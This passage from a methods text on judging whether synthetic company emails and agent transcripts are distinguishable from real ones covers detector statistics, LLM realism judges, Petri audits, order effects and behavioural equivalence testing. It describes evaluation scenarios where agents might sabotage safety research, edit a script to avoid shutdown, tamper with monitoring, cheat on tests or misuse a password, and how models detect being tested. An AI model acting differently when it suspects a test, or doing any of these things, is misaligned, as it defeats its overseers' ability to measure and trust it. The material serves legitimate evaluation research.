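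| Names | The classifier memorizes which names belong to which company | Replace the names in both corpora from one shared list |
| Headers | A mail server wrote the real headers and a script wrote the synthetic ones | Remove headers from both, then test them separately |
| Redaction marks | Only the real records contain codes or blanks | Fill them with invented details, using the same process on both corpora |
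| Length | One corpus has longer messages | Match messages by length and report the difference in length separately |
| Topic | One company trades gas and the other sells software | Compare companies in the same industry, or generate messages on the same subjects as the real ones |
| One author in both splits | The classifier recognizes an employee's signature or habits | Put all of an employee's messages in the same split |

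Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, took unusual care to limit differences in topic, length and formatting between human and generated texts. They generated a text on the same topic as each human text and told the model how many characters to write. They removed web addresses, emojis and duplicates from the human texts. They also removed bullet points, asterisks, openings like "Certainly!" and unfilled placeholders like "[your name]" from the generated texts.

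Cleaning the text this way makes sense in a study of linguistic style, but it could mislead someone testing a corpus. An email signed "[your name]" is a serious fault, and an agent that reads the email will see the uncleaned version. Testers should remove clues that come from the reference corpus, such as its age or its redactions, but leave in those that come from the generator until the builder has fixed them.

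A real message and its matched synthetic counterpart should go in the same split. If the real message is in the training set and the synthetic one is in the test set, the classifier may associate the names and subject they share with real text and mislabel the synthetic message. This can lower accuracy, even below chance.

### Studies of email

Classifiers have usually distinguished AI-written email from real email easily. *Detection of AI-Generated Emails* (2024) combined public and private collections of more than 10,000 emails and used language models to write a "copy" of each. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best, with an F1 of almost 0.99 in English and over 0.92 in Polish. F1 penalizes both missed synthetic texts and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The classifier relied heavily on typing and spelling mistakes and on statistics of sentence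 length. People who write quickly make mistakes, so the difference in errors reflects realism rather than a confound, but a corpus builder could reduce it by adding plausible errors.

*Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* had GPT-4 rewrite 369 emails by one Enron employee in the tone of the *New York Times*, then trained a small character-level neural network to distinguish the originals from the rewrites. The network correctly classified 143 of 148 held-out emails. The instruction to imitate a newspaper made the task easier because the rewrites were longer and more formal than the originals.

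The study also trained the network to separate the same employee's emails from those of 11 colleagues, all written by people. It classified 146 of 148 correctly, so telling him from other real people was at least as easy as telling him from GPT-4. That is useful for catching impostors, which is the study's purpose, but it means that 97% accuracy on the rewrites is weak evidence about whether they look artificial.

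*Beyond checkmate* (2025) paired 1,632 Enron emails with 6,289 versions written by four language models. The human emails averaged 173 words and the AI versions 145, so a classifier that had learned to label long emails as synthetic from the newspaper-style rewrites would do badly here. The study kept only internal emails with a single recipient and excluded forwarded, automated and bulk mail. This filter makes the comparison of personal writing cleaner, but the results can't show whether a generator handles announcements and forwards badly.

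In *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) present a benchmark of human and AI replies to the same Enron messages. This design is useful for training a detector, though that was not their aim, because it removes most differences in topic. They found that AI replies could come closer to human ones in length, sentiment, meaning and the choice of which messages to answer. A classifier that sees only the text of replies would miss differences in that choice. GPT-3's replies were significantly closer to the human ones than those of Google's Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers.

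All four studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies may not apply to mail from current generators.

### Why an F1 near 0.5 does not prove chance performance

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *iTAG* that trained classifiers could hardly detect their synthetic text. They generate short texts for testing programs that extract causes and effects from writing. Their method starts from a diagram of arrows, has a language model choose real-world concepts that fit it, checks and revises the choice, and then has the model write a paragraph. They compared the generated texts with real hospital notes, financial documents and court cases.

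Four trained detectors, ranging from a simple word-based one to the language model RoBERTa, had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.57 on iTAG's text, and people scored 0.51. Text from fill-in templates was far easier to recognize, with detectors scoring 0.96 to 0.99 and people 0.81. When a language model wrote directly from the diagram, the detectors scored 0.58 to 0.64.

Wang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of random guessing. That is true only of a detector that calls half of the texts synthetic. Let H and F again be the shares of synthetic and of real texts that a detector calls synthetic. With equal numbers of each,

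F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

Very different detectors can have the same F1:

| H | F | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0.52 | 68% |
| 42% | 20% | 0.52 | 61% |
| 54% | 54% | 0.52 | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.52 | 35% |

The detector in the first row never labels a real text synthetic and catches a third of the synthetic ones, so it would expose a synthetic mailbox after a few messages. Random guessing can also produce any F1 from 0, if the detector never labels a text synthetic, to 0.67, if it always does. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one detector had an average F1 of 2.5% and an accuracy of 48.5% because it labeled almost every text human.

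F1 can also make a detector look better than it is. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a random forest on 10,000 texts, 63% of them by AI. The classifier flagged 98% of the AI texts as AI, but also 74% of the human ones. Its F1, calculated from those figures, is 0.81, while a detector that labeled every text as AI would have scored 0.77.

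The iTAG detectors may well have been close to chance, since four detectors and a group of people all scored near 0.5, but the paper reports no accuracies or false-alarm rates that would confirm this. RoBERTa's F1 on iTAG's text fell from 0.61 to 0.57 as its training set grew, whereas a classifier that is gradually learning a pattern should improve. RoBERTa may have changed how often it labeled text synthetic, which would alter its F1 without changing how well it separated synthetic text from real text.

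The result is also surprising because the sample paragraph that Wang and colleagues print is a smooth explanation of how study and talent lead to success. Even a simple word-based classifier should be able to distinguish such prose from hospital notes. Somebody should repeat the test and report accuracy before corpus builders copy the method. Even if the result holds up, it concerns single passages, not email or chat.

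### Ready-made detectors and newer generators

A tester who has the synthetic corpus can train a classifier on it directly instead of using an existing detector of AI text. Results from 2026 suggest that existing detectors often fail on text unlike their training data.

Xia and colleagues trained detectors on every combination of seven language models, six styles of prompt and four kinds of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on new texts of the kind they had trained on. Their average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when only the prompt style changed, either to or from one that included three human-written examples. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles.

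A change in the kind of text can affect a detector more than a change in the model that generated it. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on answers by five other models. Another detector with the same training scored only between 0.499 and 0.607 on a different collection of questions. The five models were small or old, however, and detectors have had more trouble with newer ones. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested detectors on three models absent from their training data. The best detector was right 89% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only 69% on GPT-5. It flagged under 1% of human texts, so nearly all of its mistakes on GPT-5 were missed AI texts.

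Pudasaini and colleagues tried two detectors on models released after their training data:

| Share of AI texts missed | Detector trained on essays, news and fiction | Detector trained on a broader collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Neither is reliably better. The low figures in the right-hand column may also be misleading. They come from the random forest that flagged 74% of human texts elsewhere, so it may miss few synthetic texts because it flags nearly all texts. This test included no human texts, so it cannot rule that out.

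*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each language model and found detection relatively easy when the training and test essays came from the same model. Corpus testers can train on text from the same model that produced the corpus, provided they retrain whenever the builder changes the model or the prompts. If they use a ready-made detector, they should first run it on the reference corpus to see how many real messages it flags as synthetic.

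### Reading the features and repairing the corpus

Once a classifier succeeds, its cues tell the builder what to fix. The simplest method suits classifiers that count words. For each word w, calculate

|log P(w | real) − log P(w | synthetic)|

where P(w | real) is the word's share of all words in the real messages. A word that is 20 times as common in one corpus as in the other scores 3.0. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, the top words included "Thanks" and "FYI", which the employee used, and "Dear" and "Sincerely", which GPT-4 preferred.

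For more complicated classifiers, SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for moving a text's score toward "real" or "synthetic". Pudasaini and colleagues used it on their random forest and found that the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. Among the texts it classified correctly, the median was one paragraph for AI texts and 17 for human texts, so the classifier relied more on layout than on writing. The same could easily happen with the Enron emails, because old mail programs often broke lines at a fixed width.

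Short messages contain little evidence for these methods to use. The AI texts that the random forest mistook for human were most often 14 words long, and the human texts it mistook for AI were most often 34 words long.

The tester should also read the messages, beginning with the synthetic ones that the classifier gave the highest probability of being synthetic. The synthetic messages that it labeled as real show what the generator does well. To check whether a suspected cue matters, the tester can remove it from both corpora and retrain the classifier. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier can rely on other cues.

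Builders can easily overcorrect. In the earlier example, 55% of synthetic messages and 45% of real ones end with "Thanks". Deleting the word from every synthetic message would raise a classifier's best accuracy from 55% to 72.5%, because any message with the word would then have to be real. The builder should reduce the synthetic rate to 45% to match the real one.

After each repair, the tester needs a new classifier and new held-out messages, because a builder who keeps editing until one classifier fails may have removed only the cues that classifier used. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that a discriminator trained alongside a generator can come to rely on that generator's artifacts and become a poor test. Builders who give their generator real messages should also run the test against real messages it was not given. If the synthetic messages are harder to distinguish from the real messages the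 generator was given than from the other real messages, the generator has probably copied some of what it was given.

### Classifying threads and mailboxes

A classifier of single messages tests only item-level realism. To test realism across a thread, the tester can treat the whole thread as one item, but some classifiers can't read that much text. The RoBERTa version that Xia and colleagues used accepts at most 512 tokens, and the network in the per-sender study reads only 1,024 characters, so a thread of ten 90-word emails would not fit in either.

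One solution is to score each message separately and add up the log-odds that each is synthetic. This works for faults that recur, such as a stock phrase, but not for faults that exist only between messages. To detect those, the tester can train the classifier on features of the thread, such as the number of messages, the gaps between them, how much each reply repeats from the one before, and how similar the participants' styles are. These features would reveal the equal gaps and the repeated explanation of the Leeds order in the thread about the 400 brackets. For a mailbox, suitable features include the share of unanswered messages, the number of regular contacts and the age of the oldest thread.

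Using larger items also leaves fewer of them to test. If a tester holds out 30 of Enron's mailboxes and 30 synthetic ones, the classifier must get at least 39 of the 60 right to reach significance, the same threshold as for human raters making 60 judgments.

The items are not fully independent either. If the 200 held-out messages in the first example came from 20 employees, ten from each, and the classifier's successes on messages from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 200 messages would be worth about 105 independent ones. The z value would then fall from 2.3 to 1.6, which is no longer significant on a two-sided test. The same email also appears in both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. The tester should remove these duplicates and put people who often write to each other in the same split.

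Even when the data is split by employee, every real message still comes from one company, so the classifier may learn to recognize Enron. A stricter design is to train the classifier on Enron and one synthetic company, then test it on Avocado and a second synthetic company from the same generator. If it still separates real from synthetic text, it has probably learned a pattern that the generator produces in every company.

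## Language models as judges of realism

The agent itself is the most important discriminator in a safety test, because its behavior can change only if it detects a difference. A classifier trained on thousands of messages may find differences that no agent would detect. Testers therefore often ask the model under test, or a similar one, to tell real material from synthetic.

A language model can read a whole session at once, including file listings, message headers and error messages. If it can't recognize a test when asked to look for one, it is unlikely to recognize the same test while working on a task. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

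Nearly all the evidence concerns agent transcripts, which are full records of an agent's sessions, including its instructions, the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. Company files and messages are only one part of a transcript, so a judge may reject a transcript because of an odd instruction even if every email in it is convincing. Most of the sessions also involve programming, not office work.

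The studies mostly use Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. A tester writes a short description of a scenario. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and invents the tools' outputs, while the model under test, the target, carries out the task. The files the target opens are thus synthetic documents that the auditor writes on demand.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is how often the target model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) counted such mentions in scenarios where a model could sabotage safety research at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. But a model that mentions tests less often isn't necessarily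 worse at recognizing them. When asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling some of the scenarios from real sessions.

A model may also fail to mention a test for other reasons. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the target becomes suspicious and try something else, so the final version may contain no trace of the suspicion. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes edited scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible auditor actions back for rewriting, which together cut the rate of mentions by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. Anthropic's researchers used those mentions to guide their edits, and they acknowledge that they have no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness fell.

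A tester can instead show a judge one transcript and ask for a realism score, usually from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The judge may be a fresh copy of the target model, or the tester may ask the target itself at the end of its session.

The third measure is the realism win rate, which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed from the paired comparisons of Souly and colleagues:

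1. Take one synthetic transcript and N real ones.
2. Show the judge the synthetic transcript and one real transcript, say that one comes from a test and the other from a real user, and ask which is more realistic.
3. Repeat this with each of the other real transcripts.
4. Divide the number of pairs in which the judge preferred the synthetic transcript by N.

This is a forced choice, so the judge's accuracy is 1 minus the win rate, and guessing gives 50%. Kissane and colleagues found that single scores cluster around a few values, while the win rate changes more smoothly and is therefore better for tracking small improvements.

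In the realism game, a judge that is usually wrong still counts as telling real and synthetic transcripts apart, so raising the win rate above 50% is not a further improvement. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Petri raised the win rate from 66% to 83% when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge. By this standard, the changes made Petri's transcripts easier to tell from real ones.

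### Environment realism and task realism

Environment realism is how realistic an agent's surroundings are, including its files, tools and messages. Task realism is how plausible it is that someone would make the request or end up in the situation. Anthropic counts inconsistent tool output and obviously planted temptations as faults in the environment, and unusual authority or contradictory goals as features of the task. Testers often can't remove a task's suspicious features, because the test is about those features. In a synthetic company that is hiding a product defect, better emails make the environment more realistic, but a cover-up is still an unusual situation.

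Souly and colleagues separated the two by holding the task constant. They collected records of their institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarize the task in each. They then ran those tasks in a modified version of Petri that imitated Claude Code's instructions and tools. When models compared the simulated sessions with the real ones, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% accuracy, and most models scored below 50%.

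This is a good result for the simulated environment, but it does not prove a perfect match. A score of 62% in a forced choice implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.13, and a score far enough below 50% would also reveal a difference. The comparison may also be confounded by differences in how the models behave, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions it had generated itself.

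The same simulator did much worse on the sabotage scenarios, which every model could still distinguish from real sessions. The models' reasoning often described the scenarios as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real sessions.

Kissane and colleagues found a similar result with a scenario about shutdown. The target learned that it was about to be replaced by a new version, and it could edit the script that would shut it down. The win rate was near 0%, even with realistic surroundings. Rewriting the scenario so that the alert arrived in the middle of a detailed machine-learning project raised the win rate to 15.0%. Adding real prompts, tools and code to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

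Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test, because the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use. This is reasonable for tasks that really occur. For example, companies do hide defects, so a tester with records from a past investigation could check whether a model is as suspicious of them as it is of the synthetic ones. The same check is harder for tasks about an AI's own shutdown, because few comparable real sessions exist.

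The near-chance result on ordinary tasks may not hold for newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri re-create 50 real Claude Code sessions from their first user messages, then compared each re-creation with the original. Even when Petri used the better of their two improvements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the real session more than 80% of the time.

Stronger judges probably explain part of the difference from the earlier study, but the study design matters too. Souly and colleagues matched the two sets of tasks as a whole, while Ahlqvist and colleagues paired individual sessions. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the same re-creations with all 50 real sessions, Sonnet 4.6's win rate was 31% for ordinary Petri and 33% for its best version. Two sessions on the same task differ mainly in their environment, which apparently makes the fake easier to spot. Pairing sessions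 by task is therefore the stricter test of a synthetic company.

### What raised the win rate

In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios in which a user asked the agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, which no correct code could pass. With ordinary Petri, the average win rate was 4.6%. When they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions given to an agent), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the win rate rose to 32.8%, though the target cheated about as often as before. Real prompts and tools without the codebases also raised it substantially.

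The lower bound on total variation distance fell from about 0.70 to 0.19. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, was still correct about two-thirds of the time.

These figures come from 1,250 pairs, with each of 50 synthetic transcripts compared with the same 25 real ones. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error on 32.8% would be about 3 percentage points. But all 25 real transcripts came from the first author's work. If the outcome depended entirely on which real transcript was in the pair, the margin would be about 18 points. A larger reference set from many users would make the figure more reliable, and resampling whole transcripts would show how uncertain it is.

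With the library, the judge's reasoning contained far fewer criticisms that the synthetic session was too clean, and fewer about unrealistic users and artificial pressure. Criticisms of inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. Adding real documents to a synthetic company could cause the same problem, because later messages can contradict every added detail.

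Real examples helped little in scenarios that tested whether a chatbot flatters its users. The auditor received many genuine user messages as inspiration for its own, but the win rate barely improved. This is discouraging for synthetic correspondence. A builder can copy real code or tool definitions unchanged, but has to generate the emails of an invented warehouse manager, and showing the generator real emails may not be enough to make them realistic.

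Ahlqvist and colleagues spent more computation on each of the auditor's actions instead. The auditor drafted an action, and a copy of the target criticized whatever made it look like a test. The auditor revised the draft, and another copy of the target chose between the two versions. In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of this in parallel, and a knockout contest picked the winner. The method improved the win rate for all four targets, with each target also acting as the judge:

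| Target and judge | Ordinary Petri | With repeated critique |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The relative gains are large, but Opus 4.8 still recognized the test 93% of the time.

The critic and the judge were copies of the same model, so the method might merely have learned that model's biases. Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the Opus 4.8 transcripts and Opus 4.8 judge the GPT-5.5 transcripts on a set of coding scenarios, and the gains remained. The gains could also have come from the auditor abandoning the test, which is the easiest way to make it look real. The critics did push the auditor away from its instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, where a score for following the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. But the win rate also rose on the scenarios that the auditor continued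 to follow, so this drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

They also ran the target inside a coding agent's actual software, so its instructions and tool definitions were genuine. On the coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

### False alarms on real data

Language models also mistake real sessions for tests. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 score real transcripts one at a time, and it sometimes confidently labeled ordinary Claude Code sessions as tests. They also had it compare pairs of real transcripts from Claude Code and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It usually judged conversations with harmful requests the least realistic, followed by conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. It judged coding sessions the most realistic.

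Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a baseline measured with one judge can't correct the results of another. Unprompted false alarms were rarer, with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioning a test in about 1% of their answers to real harmful requests from WildChat.

These comparisons provide a real-versus-real baseline for the win rate. If real conversations about fraud win only 20% of their comparisons with other real conversations, a synthetic fraud case that also wins 20% is as convincing as a real one, although a tester who expected 50% would consider it a failure. The reference corpus for a company with a hidden scandal should therefore include some real scandals. If it contains only routine mail, the judge can often identify the synthetic transcript by choosing the one with more wrongdoing.

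Length can also mislead a judge. In one setup, Kissane and colleagues hid a synthetic transcript among many real ones and asked the judge to find it. The judge sometimes cited the transcript's unusual length as a reason, though tests are not generally longer than real conversations. The researchers preferred comparing transcripts in pairs, partly because this makes such shortcuts harder, but testers should still match transcripts for length.

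### Order effects

A judge model's answer can change with the order in which it sees the two transcripts. Menon tested this in a research mentoring program in March and April 2026, using ten synthetic coding sessions and ten real technical conversations from WildChat. The agent had a chance to resist shutdown in half of the synthetic sessions and to tamper with monitoring in the other half. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 judged every pair three times in each order.

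Both judges found the synthetic transcript more realistic when it came second. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but saw "a genuine research implementation" in the same transcript when it came second.

Menon also had the judges score each transcript separately. On average, no synthetic transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. The paired comparisons gave much higher figures:

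| | Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in win rate when the synthetic transcript moved from first to second | 30 to 43 points | 7 to 9 points |
| Win rate averaged over both orders | 28% to 45% | 4.4% to 7% |
| Win rate implied by single scores | 0% | 0% |

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results, as Menon recommends. This keeps the order from favoring either side, but the bias still moves the win rate toward 50%. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give any corpus an average of 50%, the same score that a corpus indistinguishable from real transcripts would get.

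More generally, whenever a judge's answer depends only on the order, the synthetic transcript wins one of the two comparisons, however poor it is. This adds at least half of the gap in win rates between the two orders to the average win rate. Half the gap is 15 to 21 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 to 4.5 points for Opus 4.5, which is most of Opus 4.5's win rate. Testers should also report how often the synthetic transcript wins in both orders, which would be 0% for a judge that always picks the same position.

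Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge in the main experiment of Kissane and colleagues. The order effect appeared again when Menon used their method of supplying real prompts, tools and code to make new transcripts. In a pilot with Opus 4.5 as judge, these transcripts won none of 50 comparisons, even in the favored second position. Menon's scenarios were different and had higher stakes, so this result doesn't disprove the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, but it suggests that a stronger judge could give a much lower figure.

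In the single scores, the judges may have separated real from synthetic transcripts partly by format, because the real ones were chats with ChatGPT and the synthetic ones were sessions with a coding agent.

Menon leaves open whether scoring transcripts individually or comparing them in pairs better reflects the awareness that matters in a test. An agent at work sees only one company and can't compare it with another, which favors individual scores. But a score of 3 means little unless the tester knows how real transcripts score. The tester can score real and synthetic transcripts separately, then calculate how often a synthetic one scores higher than a real one, counting ties as half. This gives a win rate without order effects, although there will be many ties if the scores are bunched together.

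Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that win rates changed, particularly for Opus 4.7, depending on whether the agent's instructions came before or after the conversation. They found that the measure can give inconsistent results. On average, sessions run in real agent software won 13.6% of comparisons with real sessions, slightly less than the 15.8% won by ordinary Petri sessions, but they won 59.2% of direct comparisons with ordinary Petri sessions.

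They suggest that realism may not be a single scale, since one transcript can have better tools and another a more natural user. Order effects may also contribute. Among 250 comparisons, they found 13 clear contradictions. In all 13, the ordinary Petri session beat the real session when the two were presented in one order and lost when the order was reversed.

Selecting the best of several transcripts adds another bias, because the winner's score may be partly luck. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of several versions of each audit averaged a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose it, but 17.6% on fresh ones. Testers should reserve some real transcripts for the final measurement.

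### Judging and rewriting course reviews

A judge's criticism can also guide the generator of an ordinary text corpus. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) applied this method to student reviews of university courses. In each of three cycles, a language model judged 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews one at a time. An editor model then rewrote the generator's instructions so that it would avoid the cues that had led the judge to correctly identify synthetic reviews, such as overly polished prose and a careful balance of praise and complaint.

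The judge's accuracy was 51.7% in the first cycle and 43.3% in the next two. The number of real reviews that it flagged follows from the accuracy and the number of synthetic reviews it caught:

| Cycle | Accuracy | Synthetic reviews flagged, of 30 | Real reviews flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 43.3% | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 43.3% | 0 | 4 |

The judge called almost every review real from the start, so its accuracy near 50% is weak evidence that the synthetic ones were realistic. By the third cycle, the only reviews it called synthetic were four real ones. The rewriting probably removed some of the cues this judge used, but Aperstein and Apartsin are rightly cautious about the result. They had decided in advance to treat accuracy between 40% and 60% as equivalent to guessing, and the confidence interval for the last cycle, 32% to 56%, was too wide to fit within that range.

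Another test in the same paper gave a very different result. A judge using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 97.5% of whole synthetic reviews and 15% of real ones. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the judges or the samples of reviews differed considerably.

When the GPT-5.4 judge rated sentences separately, it flagged only 37% of the synthetic ones. Aperstein and Apartsin conclude that weak evidence in each sentence accumulates over a review, but this probably explains only part of the judge's accuracy on whole reviews. A typical review had about ten sentences, and if these were independent, counting flagged sentences would give the right answer about 80% of the time. The judge was right about whole reviews more than 90% of the time, so it probably also used patterns that span several sentences, such as the balance of praise and complaint. Disjointed text alone does not explain its ratings,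 because it flagged only 19% of documents assembled from unrelated real sentences.

### Stronger judges and company records

A win rate applies only to the judge that produced it, and stronger judges generally give lower win rates. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 66% when Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% when Sonnet 4.6 was both, and 3% when Opus 4.7 was both. The target changed along with the judge, but Kissane and colleagues found in a smaller test that changing only the target made little difference.

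The judges in these win-rate studies are older models. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon could identify machine-written texts almost perfectly, so current models would probably be better than these judges at spotting synthetic transcripts. Builders should measure the win rate again whenever they plan to test a new model.

The quality of the judge also matters for counting spontaneous mentions. A member of Ahlqvist's team rated 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the target suspected a test. The average of Claude Opus 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with these ratings, while the correlation for GPT-5.4's scores was at most 0.25. Opus 5 agreed better with the human rater when it scored only this feature than when it scored about forty features at once.

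A tester could apply these methods to a synthetic organizational corpus by giving the same agent the same routine job, such as listing overdue invoices, at a real company and at the invented one. If the instructions and tools are identical, the judge has to rely mostly on the records and on what the agent does with them. The tester can then add the temptation to the invented company and measure the win rate again. The drop measures how much suspicion the temptation itself creates, as long as the real company's records contain no similar incident.

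Enron would be a poor choice of real company, because the judge may have memorized its emails. A private company may insist that the comparison stay in-house, just as the volunteers who donated Claude Code sessions to Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed only internal use.

A transcript also contains only the records that the agent opened, so the judge, like a human rater with a small sample, will miss most of the repetition in the corpus. A tester who wants to assess the whole archive could give the judge search tools and let it choose what to read.

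## Whether agents behave the same on real and synthetic data

An agent may behave normally in a company it recognizes as invented but differently in one it takes for real. Tidy records may also change its behavior, for example by making a password easier to find. To learn how much such differences matter, a tester has to compare the agent's behavior on synthetic and real records.

An agent shows behavioral equivalence if it acts the same way on synthetic data as on matched real data, within a margin the tester sets in advance. This equivalence margin is the largest difference the tester will treat as negligible, such as 3 percentage points in how often the agent uses a colleague's password. Equivalence findings cover only the behavior, agent and task that the tester measured. They are far narrower than the theoretical bound from total variation distance, but testers can establish them in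 practice.

### Ways to compare behavior

The most direct method is to run the same task on matched real and synthetic records. Suppose a real distributor of machine parts lets a tester copy its archive, and a builder generates an invented distributor with the same number of employees, the same software and similar customers. The tester then takes five steps:

1. Load each archive into an isolated copy of the same computer system, so that the agent's emails reach nobody.
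2. Give the agent the same tools and instructions in both.
3. Plant the same temptation in both, such as a note containing a colleague's password.
4. Run the agent many times on each archive.
5. Have one judge, who doesn't know which archive a run used, record how often the agent uses the password.

Apart from chance, any difference in the rate then comes from the surrounding records. But the planted note is invented in both companies, so this design can't show whether the agent would treat a genuine password note differently. If the note looks like bait, the agent may leave it alone in both companies, and the rates will match even if the synthetic records are unrealistic.

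A tester with real agent sessions but no complete archive can have a simulator continue a real session. Everything the agent reads before the simulator takes over is genuine, and the simulator's output has to be convincing for only a few steps.

Builders of search benchmarks often need to know only whether the best system on synthetic records is also the best on real ones. They can run several systems on both and compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

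ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A synthetic benchmark could double every system's error rate and still score 1, so it might be good for choosing a product but useless for estimating how often an agent leaks files.

A developer can also train a program on synthetic data and test it on real data. If the program does well, the synthetic data contain the patterns it needs for its job, but an agent might still behave differently on real and synthetic data.

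### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose an agent uses the password in 10 of 50 synthetic runs (20%) and 17 of 50 real ones (34%). The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the agent behaves the same on both, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 31 points. An ordinary significance test assumes the rates are equal, and a small experiment, like the one with 60 human judgments, often has too little data to reject that assumption.

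The two one-sided tests procedure reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the rates differ by at least the margin δ, and the tester has to show that they don't. Let p be the observed rate on synthetic records, q the rate on real ones, d = p − q, and n the number of runs in each condition. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n)

and the tester can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if both

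(d + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (δ − d)/SE > 1.645

The two inequalities rule out a synthetic rate that is too low or too high. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

If an agent misbehaves 8% of the time in both conditions, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / δ²

runs in each. The 1.282 gives each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. With a margin of 3 points, n is about 1,400. A narrower margin needs many more runs, and so does a small difference between the true rates:

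| Margin | Runs per condition if both true rates are 8% | Runs per condition if they are 8% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 630 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 3,150 | 9,600 |
| 1 point | 12,600 | No number is enough |

With 1,400 runs in each condition and a margin of 3 points, observed rates of 8% and 9% would pass the equivalence test, while 8% and 9.5% would fail. With 10,000 runs in each, 8% and 9% would be both significantly different and equivalent, because the difference would be genuine but smaller than the tester cares about.

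The margin should depend on the decision the test informs. If a company will deploy any agent that misuses passwords less than 20% of the time, it hardly matters whether the true rate is 5% or 11%. If the acceptable rate is 1%, a margin of 3 points is useless. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. A real-versus-real baseline also helps set the margin. If the same agent misuses passwords in 6% of runs at one real firm and 12% at another, it makes little sense to require a synthetic firm to match either within 1 point.

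These sample sizes assume independent runs. If 1,400 runs cover only 14 tasks, the tester should calculate the difference for each task and base the confidence interval on how much it varies between tasks. Calculating the differences by task also exposes opposite effects that an average would hide. An agent that misbehaves 10 percentage points more often on half of the synthetic tasks and 10 points less often on the other half would show no difference overall.

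### Rare behavior and imperfect judges

The most serious misbehavior may never occur in a test. If an agent does something zero times in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 runs. Zero cases in 300 synthetic runs and 300 real ones would therefore be compatible with a true rate of 1% on real data and 0.01% on synthetic data.
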